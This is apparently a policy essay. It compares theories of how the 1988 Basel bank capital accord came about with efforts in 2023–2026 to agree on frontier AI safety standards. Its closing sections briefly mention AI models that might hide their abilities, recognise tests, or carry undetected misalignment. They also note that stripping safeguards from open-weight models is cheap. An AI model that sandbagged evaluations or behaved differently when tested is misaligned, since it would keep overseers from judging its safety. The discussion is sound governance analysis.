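Like Japan's Ministry of Finance, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England could use foreign help against their own banks. Both had met resistance at home, and politicians in both countries were considering taking away some of their powers. From 2004 on, political scientists looked for the accord's origins in these domestic troubles, while historians checked their explanations against the archives.

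### When no policy at home is safe

Singer (2004), in *Capital Rules*, starts from the premise that legislators let regulators set the rules but can intervene if they dislike the results. Voters complain to legislators when banks look unsafe, and banks complain when they lose business because of strict rules. A regulator who wants to avoid intervention therefore needs a policy that provokes neither voters nor banks.

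Suppose, with invented numbers, that voters will accept any minimum capital requirement of at least 5% and banks will accept anything up to 7%. The regulator can safely choose any figure from 5% to 7%. Then a large bank fails, and voters want at least 7%. Foreign banks with little capital also start winning customers, and domestic banks will no longer accept more than 6%. No figure now satisfies both groups. But if foreign regulators raise their minimums too, domestic banks lose less business by complying and might accept up to 8%. The regulator can then choose any figure from 7% to 8%.

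Singer therefore expects regulators to seek common rules when confidence in financial firms is falling and foreign firms under looser rules are gaining. Both conditions held in the United States by the mid-1980s. Continental Illinois had collapsed, and Japanese banks were growing fast. Their share of the assets of the world's twenty largest banks rose from just over 25% in 1981 to 70% in 1988, according to Prabhakar's *Varieties of Regulation* (2013). The American agencies tried to act alone in January 1986, but American banks objected, and by the autumn the agencies were negotiating with Britain, much as Singer would expect.

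The Bank of England was in similar trouble. In 1984 it had to rescue Johnson Matthey Bankers, a London bank that had lent too much to a few weak borrowers. Prabhakar reports that the Treasury then drafted its own capital rules for a new banking act, and that Nigel Lawson, the finance minister, considered taking bank supervision away from the Bank. British banks were also losing business in London to Japanese banks with little capital. Singer's account explains why Britain was so willing to join better than accounts that begin with the US Congress.

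### Why securities regulators failed to agree

Singer tests the argument on a negotiation that failed. From 1988 to 1992, securities regulators discussed a common capital standard for securities firms, such as stockbrokers and investment banks, through their international body, IOSCO. The US Securities and Exchange Commission was the main opponent. American securities firms were among the strongest in the world and already had to meet a strict national rule. They were not asking Congress for protection from lightly regulated foreign firms, so the Commission had little to gain from a common standard and might have had to accept one weaker than its own.

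The United States led one negotiation and blocked the other within a few years. It had great market power in both industries, so market power alone cannot explain the difference. Yoshimoto notes that securities and insurance regulators still had only loose international principles long after bank supervisors had agreed on a numerical standard.

Confidence is hard to measure, though, without looking at what regulators went on to do. American share prices had crashed in October 1987, and the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert failed in 1990. From these facts alone, one might have expected the Commission to want common rules too. Competition is the clearer difference between the two cases.

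Singer's argument also works less well for Japan. Japanese banks had high credit ratings and were winning business, so their regulator should have had plenty of acceptable policies and no need for foreign help. The banks did resist, but the Ministry of Finance had been trying to raise their capital for years.

### Foreign pressure that the ministry could use

Tamura explains the ministry's behaviour as a two-level game, an idea from the political scientist Robert Putnam. A negotiator bargains at once with foreigners and with domestic interest groups, and can use each negotiation to influence the other. The ministry could tell foreigners that its banks would never accept a rule that didn't count hidden reserves as capital, and tell its banks that foreigners would insist on more capital. The Japanese word for foreign pressure that changes domestic policy is *gaiatsu*.

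The best evidence for this came after the accord. In 1992 the ministry got a capital requirement into Japan's banking law for the first time, eleven years after the banks had defeated a similar attempt. Other countries were writing the accord into law, so the ministry could present its own bill as normal. It also helped that financial scandals at home in the summer of 1991 had made banks unpopular, and that the same law let banks enter the securities business through subsidiaries, which they had wanted for decades.

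In May 1992 Masaki Tsuchida, the head of the ministry's Banking Bureau, also told parliament that Japan would not seek a lower standard, although its banks needed one. The investment bank Salomon Brothers had estimated in 1991 that with the Nikkei share index at 19,500, the average capital ratio of eleven city banks would be 7.61%, below the 8% minimum. The index stood at around 19,000 for much of the early 1990s. If the ministry had accepted the accord only under duress, it would have had every reason to ask for relief. Yoshimasa Nishimura, who later headed the bureau, called the thin capital of the 1960s to 1980s an "anomaly". A former Bank of England official told Prabhakar that the Japanese "were willing participants".

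The ministry was less successful at managing its banks in 1987 than the two-level theory suggests. It tried to make the new rules easier to meet by letting banks sell packages of their loans to investors. Housing loans, about 10% of the city banks' assets, were the obvious place to start. But Japan's long-term credit banks objected because the packages would compete with bonds that only they could issue. Plans to let banks raise capital through convertible bonds and preferred shares met similar opposition, which left subordinated debt, an expensive alternative. Tamura concedes that the banks softened their position mainly because share prices were rising.

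The ministry also protected the banks from parts of the accord. In April 1988 it proposed to deduct banks' holdings of each other's shares from their capital only when the banks had deliberately arranged the holdings to boost it, and it interpreted "deliberately" in the banks' favor. Tamura sets four tests of whether a country is serious about the standard: a legal requirement, banks that meet the ratio, sound accounting, and prompt action against weak banks. By 1992 Japan had passed only the first two.

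The ministry, then, wanted a capital rule but was not willing to accept every consequence of enforcing it. Part of the Japanese state still gained something it had long wanted, which counts against the claim that the United States simply coerced Japan but does not show that Japanese banks had a free choice.

### The Federal Reserve and its rivals in Washington

Prabhakar thinks the Federal Reserve also negotiated abroad to win an argument at home, in its case with the other American regulators. William Seidman, who became chairman of the FDIC in 1985, opposed risk-weighted capital rules, saying he was "not for regulators substituting their judgment for business people" on which assets were riskiest. He and his predecessor, William Isaac, preferred to charge riskier banks more for deposit insurance.

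The Federal Reserve also risked losing some of its own powers. Vice President George H. W. Bush proposed to leave it supervising only the largest bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, and to give most other supervision to a new commission. The heads of the agencies quarrelled so badly at one meeting in the winter of 1984 that Bush told them off. Volcker persuaded the administration to let the Federal Reserve keep its powers, and Congress never passed the plan.

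In Prabhakar's account, a Basel standard suited the Federal Reserve because it was not legally binding. A treaty would have needed approval in Washington and a common position among the agencies, which had not agreed on one. A Basel standard needed neither. Yet once the central bank governors had endorsed it, the FDIC and the Comptroller would have to adopt it or embarrass the United States abroad. The Federal Reserve could also apply it to holding companies, which owned 92% of American banks by the start of the 1990s, and so influence banks that the other two agencies supervised.

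Isaac, who had left the FDIC before the agreement, later said that the FDIC had signed for the sake of "interagency harmony". In return, it insisted on keeping a simple ratio of capital to all assets alongside the Basel ratio, and this became part of American rules in the early 1990s. So the FDIC accepted something it disliked, but it also got much of what it wanted.

But the agencies were less divided than the theory requires. All three had announced the risk-based proposal of January 1986 together, and they all put their names to the US–UK agreement, with a footnote on the point they could not settle. The Comptroller had sat on the Basel Committee since 1978 and the FDIC since 1984, so the Federal Reserve could not simply surprise them with a finished text. The 1986 proposal was stopped by the banks' complaint about foreign competition, not by another agency's veto.

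Prabhakar treats this concern about competition as mostly a public justification, pointing out that the Federal Reserve readily conceded on Japan's hidden reserves. Yet Corrigan told Congress in 1987 that he put the greatest emphasis on "moving Japanese bank capital standards into closer alignment with emerging international standards". The Federal Reserve may have conceded because it cared about competition, since a standard without Japan would not have helped American banks. Rivalry with the FDIC probably made an international agreement more attractive, but Singer's explanation fits the timing better.

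The non-binding form of the accord is weak evidence too. The Basel Committee had never issued anything binding and had no power to. Any regulator that took a proposal there would have ended up with a non-binding standard, whether or not it had rivals at home.

### What a veto was worth

Prabhakar explains the accord's terms by the Committee's need for consensus. The argument can be illustrated with a scale for the definition of capital, from 0 (strictest) to 10 (loosest). If the talks fail, the definition stays at 0. West Germany would most like 2, and the United States and Britain would like 8. West Germany accepts any definition from 0 to 4, because none of these is further from 2 than 0 is, and vetoes anything looser. The best the Federal Reserve can get is therefore 4, however large the American market is. Under majority voting, it could have ignored West Germany and sought votes from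 countries that also wanted a looser definition, such as France and Japan.

West Germany was well placed to hold out because its officials arrived with a settled position. The central bank, the bank regulator and the banks' associations had already agreed on the 1985 law. German law requires the government to consult the banks' associations before changing banking rules, so German delegates could not easily make concessions in Basel and explain them at home later. American delegates came from agencies that were still arguing with each other.

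This helps explain why the two countries with the largest financial centres gave up their own definition of the strongest capital. But the talks probably did not start from 0 on the scale. Prabhakar takes that starting point from the strict definition that supervisors had used to compare banks. If the talks had failed, each country would have kept its own rules, most of which counted much besides equity as capital. West German banks would have gone on competing with lightly capitalised foreign rivals, so West Germany had reason to accept an agreement looser than 4. It eventually accepted subordinated debt and hidden reserves in Tier 2, although it had opposed both.

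Japan also had a veto, and used its leverage to loosen the definition of capital. The Committee gave both West Germany and Japan some of what they wanted by splitting capital into two tiers, one strict and one permissive. A single scale from strict to loose cannot represent that compromise.

### Why the accord left so much discretion

Yoshimoto asks why regulators who supposedly wanted equal competition accepted an accord that each country could apply so differently, and proposes that they also wanted a new way to control banks. For decades, regulators had kept banks safe by limiting competition and the kinds of business banks could do. From the 1970s, large companies increasingly borrowed by selling bonds directly to investors, so banks lost some of their best customers and made riskier loans to replace the income. Regulators began to relax the old limits and needed something to put in their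 place.

Yoshimoto thinks a country's response depended on whether its banks and companies could do without bank lending. A bank that may deal in securities can earn fees on business that needs less capital. A company that can sell bonds suffers less if its bank lends less. The table compares five countries on both points. The last column gives Quillin's score for how strictly each had applied the accord by 1992, on a scale from 12 (the bare minimum) to 24 (the strictest possible).

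| Country | Bank loans as a share of companies' funding, 1980–84 | Securities business open to banks | Strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 11.1% | Wide | 17 |
| United States | 12.9% | Narrow, then wider by the late 1980s | 16 |
| Britain | 12.4% | Wide | 14 |
| France | 48.9% | Wide | 13 |
| Japan | 31.7% | Narrow | 13 |

American regulators were loosening the limits on banks' securities business as they pressed for more capital. In early 1987, while dealing with Japan, Corrigan published a plan to do both. American banks were worried about rivals at home as well as abroad. In 1986, a J.P. Morgan spokesman complained that investment banks would not have to meet the proposed capital rule. Yoshimoto argues that once banks and regulators were getting the changes they wanted at home, they could be generous to Japan.

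Five countries are too few to prove this, and the scores are close together. France and Japan have the same score, although Yoshimoto classes France as meeting the minimum and Japan as evading it. The United States changes category partway through Yoshimoto's account, which makes it easier to fit to the theory. Yoshimoto admits that Britain was more active than the theory predicts, and reasonably offers the argument as a supplement to accounts based on competition.

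### What the archives changed

For *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*, Goodhart had special access to the Committee's records and interviewed many of the people involved. Earlier writers had relied mainly on public statements and interviews, which made the US–UK agreement look like a sudden invention. The records show that the Committee already had a similar framework, and that West Germany, which earlier accounts of the accord barely mentioned, was as much of an obstacle as Japan.

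They also show how unusual Japan's behaviour was. Japanese delegates normally said little, partly because Tokyo replaced them too often for them to build expertise. The smaller countries rarely held out alone either. Japan's long fight over hidden reserves was therefore a sign of how much the reserves mattered to it.

The archival evidence still leaves an important role for American pressure. Cooke wrote to the chairman of the G10 governors on 1 March 1984 that he did not expect to achieve convergence easily or quickly, and Volcker won the Committee its new mandate later that month. But in March 1986 Cooke recorded that he had "no firm steer from Governors" on whether to press ahead. The Committee had the ideas, but without outside pressure it might have gone on discussing them for years.

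Drach adds the records of several central banks and commercial banks. He points to the members' own wish for stronger banks, the EEC's work on a common ratio, and a change of outlook among supervisors, who came to rely more on capital as a tool. *Supervisors against regulation?* (Drach 2020) extends this work back to 1976–1982, when supervisors were dealing with the risk of lending to particular countries before the debt crisis began.

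Archives have a bias too, because supervisors' minutes record what they met to discuss, which was capital. A warning about market access, given over dinner or by telephone, might never have been written down. The records are therefore strong evidence that members had their own reasons to agree, but weaker evidence that nobody threatened them.

### The explanations against the same facts

The table compares the main accounts, including the four older ones, with five facts. If an account appears in neither column for a fact, it barely addresses that fact or fits it only partly.

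| Fact | Supports | Weakens |
|---|---|---|
| The United States pressed first and then made a deal with Britain | Kapstein, Singer, Prabhakar | Simmons |
| Japan fought over the definition of capital but accepted a common standard in principle within five months | Tamura | Oatley and Nabors |
| American banks had to hold more capital, while Japanese banks raised it cheaply and their shareholders probably gained | Tamura, Yoshimoto | Oatley and Nabors |
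| West Germany won a strict definition of Tier 1 | Prabhakar, Drach | Oatley and Nabors, Simmons, Genschel and Plümper |
| About a hundred countries outside the talks adopted the accord | Simmons, Genschel and Plümper | Oatley and Nabors |

The first fact is the least useful for choosing between the accounts, because the United States would lead under nearly all of them. It is evidence against Simmons's account only because the American agencies waited for other countries before finishing their own rules, whereas Simmons expected them to go ahead without waiting.

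West Germany's success is the hardest fact to explain with Genschel and Plümper's argument. They argue that the United States, Britain and Japan were enough to make a standard work. These three settled their main dispute in London on 13 September 1987 and could then have gone ahead alone. Instead, the Committee adopted the Brussels definition of capital within five days. One explanation is that the Committee needed consensus. Another is that Britain would soon have to follow an EEC directive on capital, so it had good reason to avoid a conflicting Basel standard. Both probably mattered, but the evidence does not show which mattered more.

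Most of the accounts fit together because they explain different stages. Singer best explains why American and British regulators wanted a common standard when they did. Kapstein and the archival historians explain why the members could agree on a method so quickly, and Tamura explains why Japan's regulators were willing to bargain. Prabhakar explains why the leading countries had to make concessions. Simmons explains why the standard spread, as do Genschel and Plümper.

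Oatley and Nabors's account is the hardest to reconcile with the others, because their claim that the accord offered no joint gains conflicts with Tamura's evidence that Japan's Ministry of Finance wanted a capital rule. A weaker version of their argument is compatible with that evidence. In this version, American politicians hoped to shift costs to Japanese banks, and the banks feared losing access to New York and London. The ministry could have welcomed that fear, since it made the banks more willing to accept a rule they had defeated in 1981.

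## Attempts by leading states to agree on AI safety, 2023 to 2026

The United States and Britain have worked together on AI safety since 2023, mostly on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models, which only a handful of companies can build). They have not agreed on a binding safety minimum, a legal rule that would stop a company from training or releasing such a model unless it meets a stated requirement.

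The European Union has gone further than either country. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, test how well they withstand attacks and report serious incidents (Mehta 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*). These duties are binding in 27 countries, but the Act does not set a level of danger above which a developer must withhold a model.

### The American and British institutes

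The United States and Britain both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On 1 April 2024 they signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institutes would align their testing methods, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model and look into exchanging staff. The memorandum covered how to test models but set no minimum safety result for them to achieve.

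The US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published their findings in November and December 2024. The companies gave them access voluntarily, and neither institute had the power to stop a release.

Some researchers hoped the institutes would write standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) sets out three ways for them to cooperate, including one that would start with the countries that signed a declaration at a second summit, in Seoul, and one that would be open to the whole world.

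Both governments then moved away from the language of safety. President Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI in January 2025. The next month, both countries declined to sign the declaration of a third summit, in Paris, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, this attracted a lot of comment because Britain had championed AI safety at Bletchley. In June the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mehta describes its new mission as putting innovation first and concentrating evaluations on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks.

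The new names probably make the change look bigger than it is. Cyberattacks and biological weapons were already among the main dangers the two institutes tested for in 2024. The British institute still works on the risk of losing control of AI, and briefed the prime minister on it in November 2026.

In September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. It said their AI institutes would work together to measure what models can do and to develop standards. The deal was not legally binding and set no minimum safety standard. American officials suspended it that December over Britain's digital services tax and food standards. By including AI in a broad economic deal, the two governments had exposed their cooperation on it to unrelated trade disputes.

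### The United States and China

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but required nothing of developers. Later that month Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement.

The two presidents made a more specific commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This set a clear limit on one use of AI, but it included no way to check compliance and does not apply to the companies that build frontier models.

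In July 2025 the United States and China published competing plans within days of each other. The American plan aimed to remove regulation and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that govern AI. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither plan included a minimum safety standard for both countries.

Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public in China have had to follow binding rules on content, data and security, and many must pass a security assessment. The rules deal more with what a chatbot may say than with whether a powerful model could escape human control. On 3 November 2026, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency said that the country planned to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The agency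 did not say what level of safety the standards would require.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September 2026 that he would use the presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

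Burnham gave more detail on 30 November. In a statement published as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and said humans must always keep control. He called for a "Manchester Compact" with four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
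- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

None of these is a binding minimum yet. The second and third would be fairly easy to turn into law, because a regulator can tell whether a company reported an incident or let an expert in. The first would be much harder, because nobody has a reliable test of whether people could still control a more capable model. The AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and have not been reliably proven to work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

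The institute is due to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham also offered its expertise to other countries, and to AI companies that want an independent evaluation. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI, but he named no government that had agreed to join the compact.

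Britain has no comparable law to offer as a model. The government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It is pressing ahead with a cybersecurity bill that would make essential services and data centres report serious attacks within 24 hours. This requirement would be binding, but it is meant to protect the likely victims of an attack and would not make developers prove that their models are safe.

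### American plans, voluntary and binding

In June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). By mid-July each had published a plan. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about how large a role the US government should have.

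That summer, Washington had a financial regulator other than the Basel Committee in mind as a model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* expected the industry and the administration to converge on something like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private body, funded by its members, that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under government supervision. It can punish firms that break its rules, but it has no role in getting other countries to adopt them.

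In October the White House and some of the leading companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path toward self-regulation. The administration has also taken more forceful steps. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also says that a bill requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would, in effect, write the administration's current practice into law.

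That bill was one of three serious proposals on frontier AI before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. The table shows how they differ, according to Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Binding safety minimum |
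|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Yes, in standards that the government would set |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organisations | Yes, in the form of government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent organisations | No |

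The SAFE AI Act is the strictest. It would let the government test a model before a company used it internally, as well as before public release. CAISI could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

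The act's sponsors published an outline on 19 November. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promised civil penalties for violations and called the federal requirements "a floor – not a ceiling", so US states could require more (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But officials would still have to write the standards. Most measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once.

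Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among the original cosponsors. The bill was meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws by setting uniform national rules on audits, transparency and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stricter state laws in place. Obernolte had not signed on to the revision by December, though Trahan said they were still talking.

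Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may help all three proposals. But none is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties, with one Republican supporting it.

### Certifying countries and restricting trade

An American law would apply to the American market, but other countries could still let their own developers do as they liked. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade to deal with this. Two of the paper's twelve authors are from Microsoft, which would have to follow the rules.

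Under the plan, a group of like-minded states would found an International AI Organization. It would work with national regulators to set standards, and then certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to adopt the standards in its own law and show that it could enforce them. The enforcement requirement comes from the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, which also judges whether a country's rules work in practice.

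Certified countries would then restrict trade with the rest in two ways:

- They would refuse AI products from uncertified countries, and other goods that such AI had helped to make.
- They could also refuse to sell uncertified countries the things needed to build AI, such as specialised chips.

If country X failed certification, its companies could not sell a chatbot in a certified country. A carmaker in another country that used X's AI to design a car could not sell the car in a certified country either, so companies outside X would also have a reason to avoid X's AI.

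Aviation offers a working precedent: the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards, and can bar the airlines of those that don't. AI would be harder to check, because a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car which AI helped to design it, whereas an airliner is hard to hide. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

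An agreement like this can fail because every member would rather leave punishment to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement itself a condition of certification. Suppose A, B and C are certified, and C keeps buying AI from uncertified X because it is cheap. C would lose its certificate, and A and B would then have to stop buying AI from C. Enforcement, which normally takes political effort, would become the default, and members would need to make that effort to avoid it.

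This works less well if C is a very large market, because A and B might weaken the rule rather than bear the cost of cutting C off. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that left only a weaker agreement, or none. They also expect the stricter version to be harder to launch.

In support, they cite research finding that international treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. That may be because states agree to trade penalties mainly on matters where they already want the treaty to work.

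The plan would let a small group start and admit others later. Trager and colleagues think this may be the only way to get an early agreement, and that the prospect of a small group going ahead could make a broad agreement easier to reach. For this they rely on the bodies that govern aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering, not on the Basel accord.

Trager and colleagues outline what a safety minimum could require, without fixing one. Countries would license large data centres, models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and the companies that train those models. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed companies. The example threshold for models was 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which leading models now far exceed. They expected the figure to need adjusting over time.

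Two problems may be harder to fix. The first is spying, since an inspector from a rival state could learn how a leading company builds its models. The plan therefore leaves inspection of companies to their own governments unless a country asks the new organisation to do it. The second is that the most powerful states have less in common on AI than they did on nuclear power or aviation. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China because of military and economic rivalry. Trager and colleagues say that a certificate would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying such chips. China could then meet the standard and still not get them, so it would have much less reason to join.

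*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier plans and recommends a treaty requiring strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The treaty would set a binding minimum, but governments would have to give their institutes powers that the American and British institutes lacked when they tested models in 2024.

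### A proposal modelled on Basel

Mehta explicitly uses the Basel Committee as a model, because its members apply common standards through their own supervisors. Under this proposal, bodies such as CAISI, the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute would report in a common format and recognise one another's work.

The plan's technical content comes mostly from Basel III, not from the 1988 accord. The plan applies to models that companies use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell and which the law covers least. AI companies would need stronger safeguards for riskier models, just as banks need more capital for riskier assets. These safeguards could include more testing, outside audits, tighter isolation from other systems or slower deployment.

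Mehta proposes three measures of risk. The first estimates how much damage a model could do if it acted against its developer's intentions:

damage score = training computation × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each range from 0 to 1. A model with training computation of 100 units, autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.4 scores 20. If the company connects it to twice as many systems and its reach rises to 0.8, it scores 40 and needs stronger safeguards. A model isolated from all other systems would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for very capable models in case someone connects them later.

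The second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has good access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, before any adjustment for independence, 100 hours with full access to the model's internals count as 100, and 100 hours through an ordinary public interface count as 20. The third measure is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

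The damage score has a weakness that a fixed capital ratio does not. Mehta measures autonomy and reach against the most autonomous and most widely used models so far. If a model has the top autonomy score of 1 and a rival then builds one that is twice as autonomous, the first model's autonomy score falls to 0.5 and its damage score halves, although it is as dangerous as before. If regulators based a minimum on this score, the requirements for existing models would loosen as the industry built more dangerous ones. Mehta would partly offset this by tightening safeguards across the industry whenever capabilities were rising quickly.

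Mehta would begin with a voluntary pilot in the United States, run by CAISI and the Commerce Department office that handles export controls. Neither has the power to make companies report AI incidents.

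## Could two states do the same for AI

When American bank regulators approached the Bank of England in 1986, they already had the legal power to order a bank to raise capital. The agencies in Mehta's plan have no comparable power over AI companies. It also helped the bank regulators that no international bank could give up doing business in New York and London, that supervisors could calculate a capital ratio, and that the two countries' methods were already similar. Japan was open to a deal, and banks elsewhere benefited from meeting the standard.

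### Chips, cloud services and customers

An AI developer needs advanced chips, data centres to run them in and paying customers. A government that controls access to any of these could deny it to developers that ignore a safety standard.

Chips look like the best source of leverage. Early in 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that China had one company near the frontier, and that whether it stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get. The United States kept restricting chip sales, but Chinese developers did not fall far behind.

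The best evidence comes from an investigation that two Republican committee chairmen published on 20 November 2026. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which worked with the House committee on China, an American developer tested the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US export restrictions, and reported that it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen attribute much of China's progress to copying the outputs of American models. They have a reason to stress this because they want tougher measures against China. If they are right, though, the United States might gain more by guarding its models than by withholding chips.

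Withholding chips also works slowly. A bank shut out of New York in 1987 would have lost business at once, but a developer that cannot buy new chips can keep using its old ones, and anyone who has downloaded its models can keep using those.

Chinese companies give away many of their models as open weights, publishing the model's internal numbers so that anyone can run a copy. American companies use them widely. Airbnb uses Chinese models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and neither company has paid a Chinese developer.

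This makes a market-access threat much weaker than it was for banks. Alibaba receives no income from Airbnb that Washington could take away. A ban would hurt American users more, at least at first. DoorDash estimated that it might need six months to replace one model built into a larger system. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who warned that such political pressure would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that argument, but DoorDash's estimate supports it.

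The US government could still order cloud companies and large businesses to stop running unapproved models, and most would probably obey. It would have more trouble with everyone else, because a user can rename a downloaded model and build it into another product. The chairmen also found that removing a model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. Criminals would ignore a ban. The attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports.

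American leverage could grow if Chinese developers start charging for their models, because a developer that depends on American revenue could be threatened with losing it. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. For now, the threat would work best against companies that keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them.

### The lack of a capital ratio

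Bank supervisors in Tokyo and Washington agree on what a capital ratio is meant to calculate, though they may disagree about the inputs, as Japan's unrecognised loan losses showed.

AI companies argue that their models are safe mostly in words. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful goals or tendencies that its tests have missed, and that several kinds of catastrophic harm are "likely to be mitigated". It also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, the models might be hiding some of their abilities or recognising tests more often than the company believes.

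Regulators could not easily turn such claims into a minimum. Suppose a model is safe only if three independent claims are all true, and each is "likely". An evaluator who takes "likely" to mean 90% would put the chance that all three are true at 73%, while one who takes it to mean 70% would put it at 34%. A company could attach a number to each word, but the number would still be a judgement.

In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the Anthropic report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling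 out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

The most important doubt for an international standard is whether AI evaluations reliably give worse results for more dangerous models. A bank that loses money will sooner or later report less capital, unless it hides the loss. If evaluation results don't reliably track danger in the same way, a minimum based on them would not separate safe models from unsafe ones.

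The October review was also light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much better access for a second project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Even the people who saw this evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

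METR's main result was an estimate that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Amodei has since proposed legal "speed limits" on AI development. If the limit were twice the old pace, no one could tell from this estimate whether Anthropic was complying, because the range extends both below and above the limit.

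Thresholds that companies set for themselves have the same problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but two countries could hardly enforce a common minimum that each developer can redefine.

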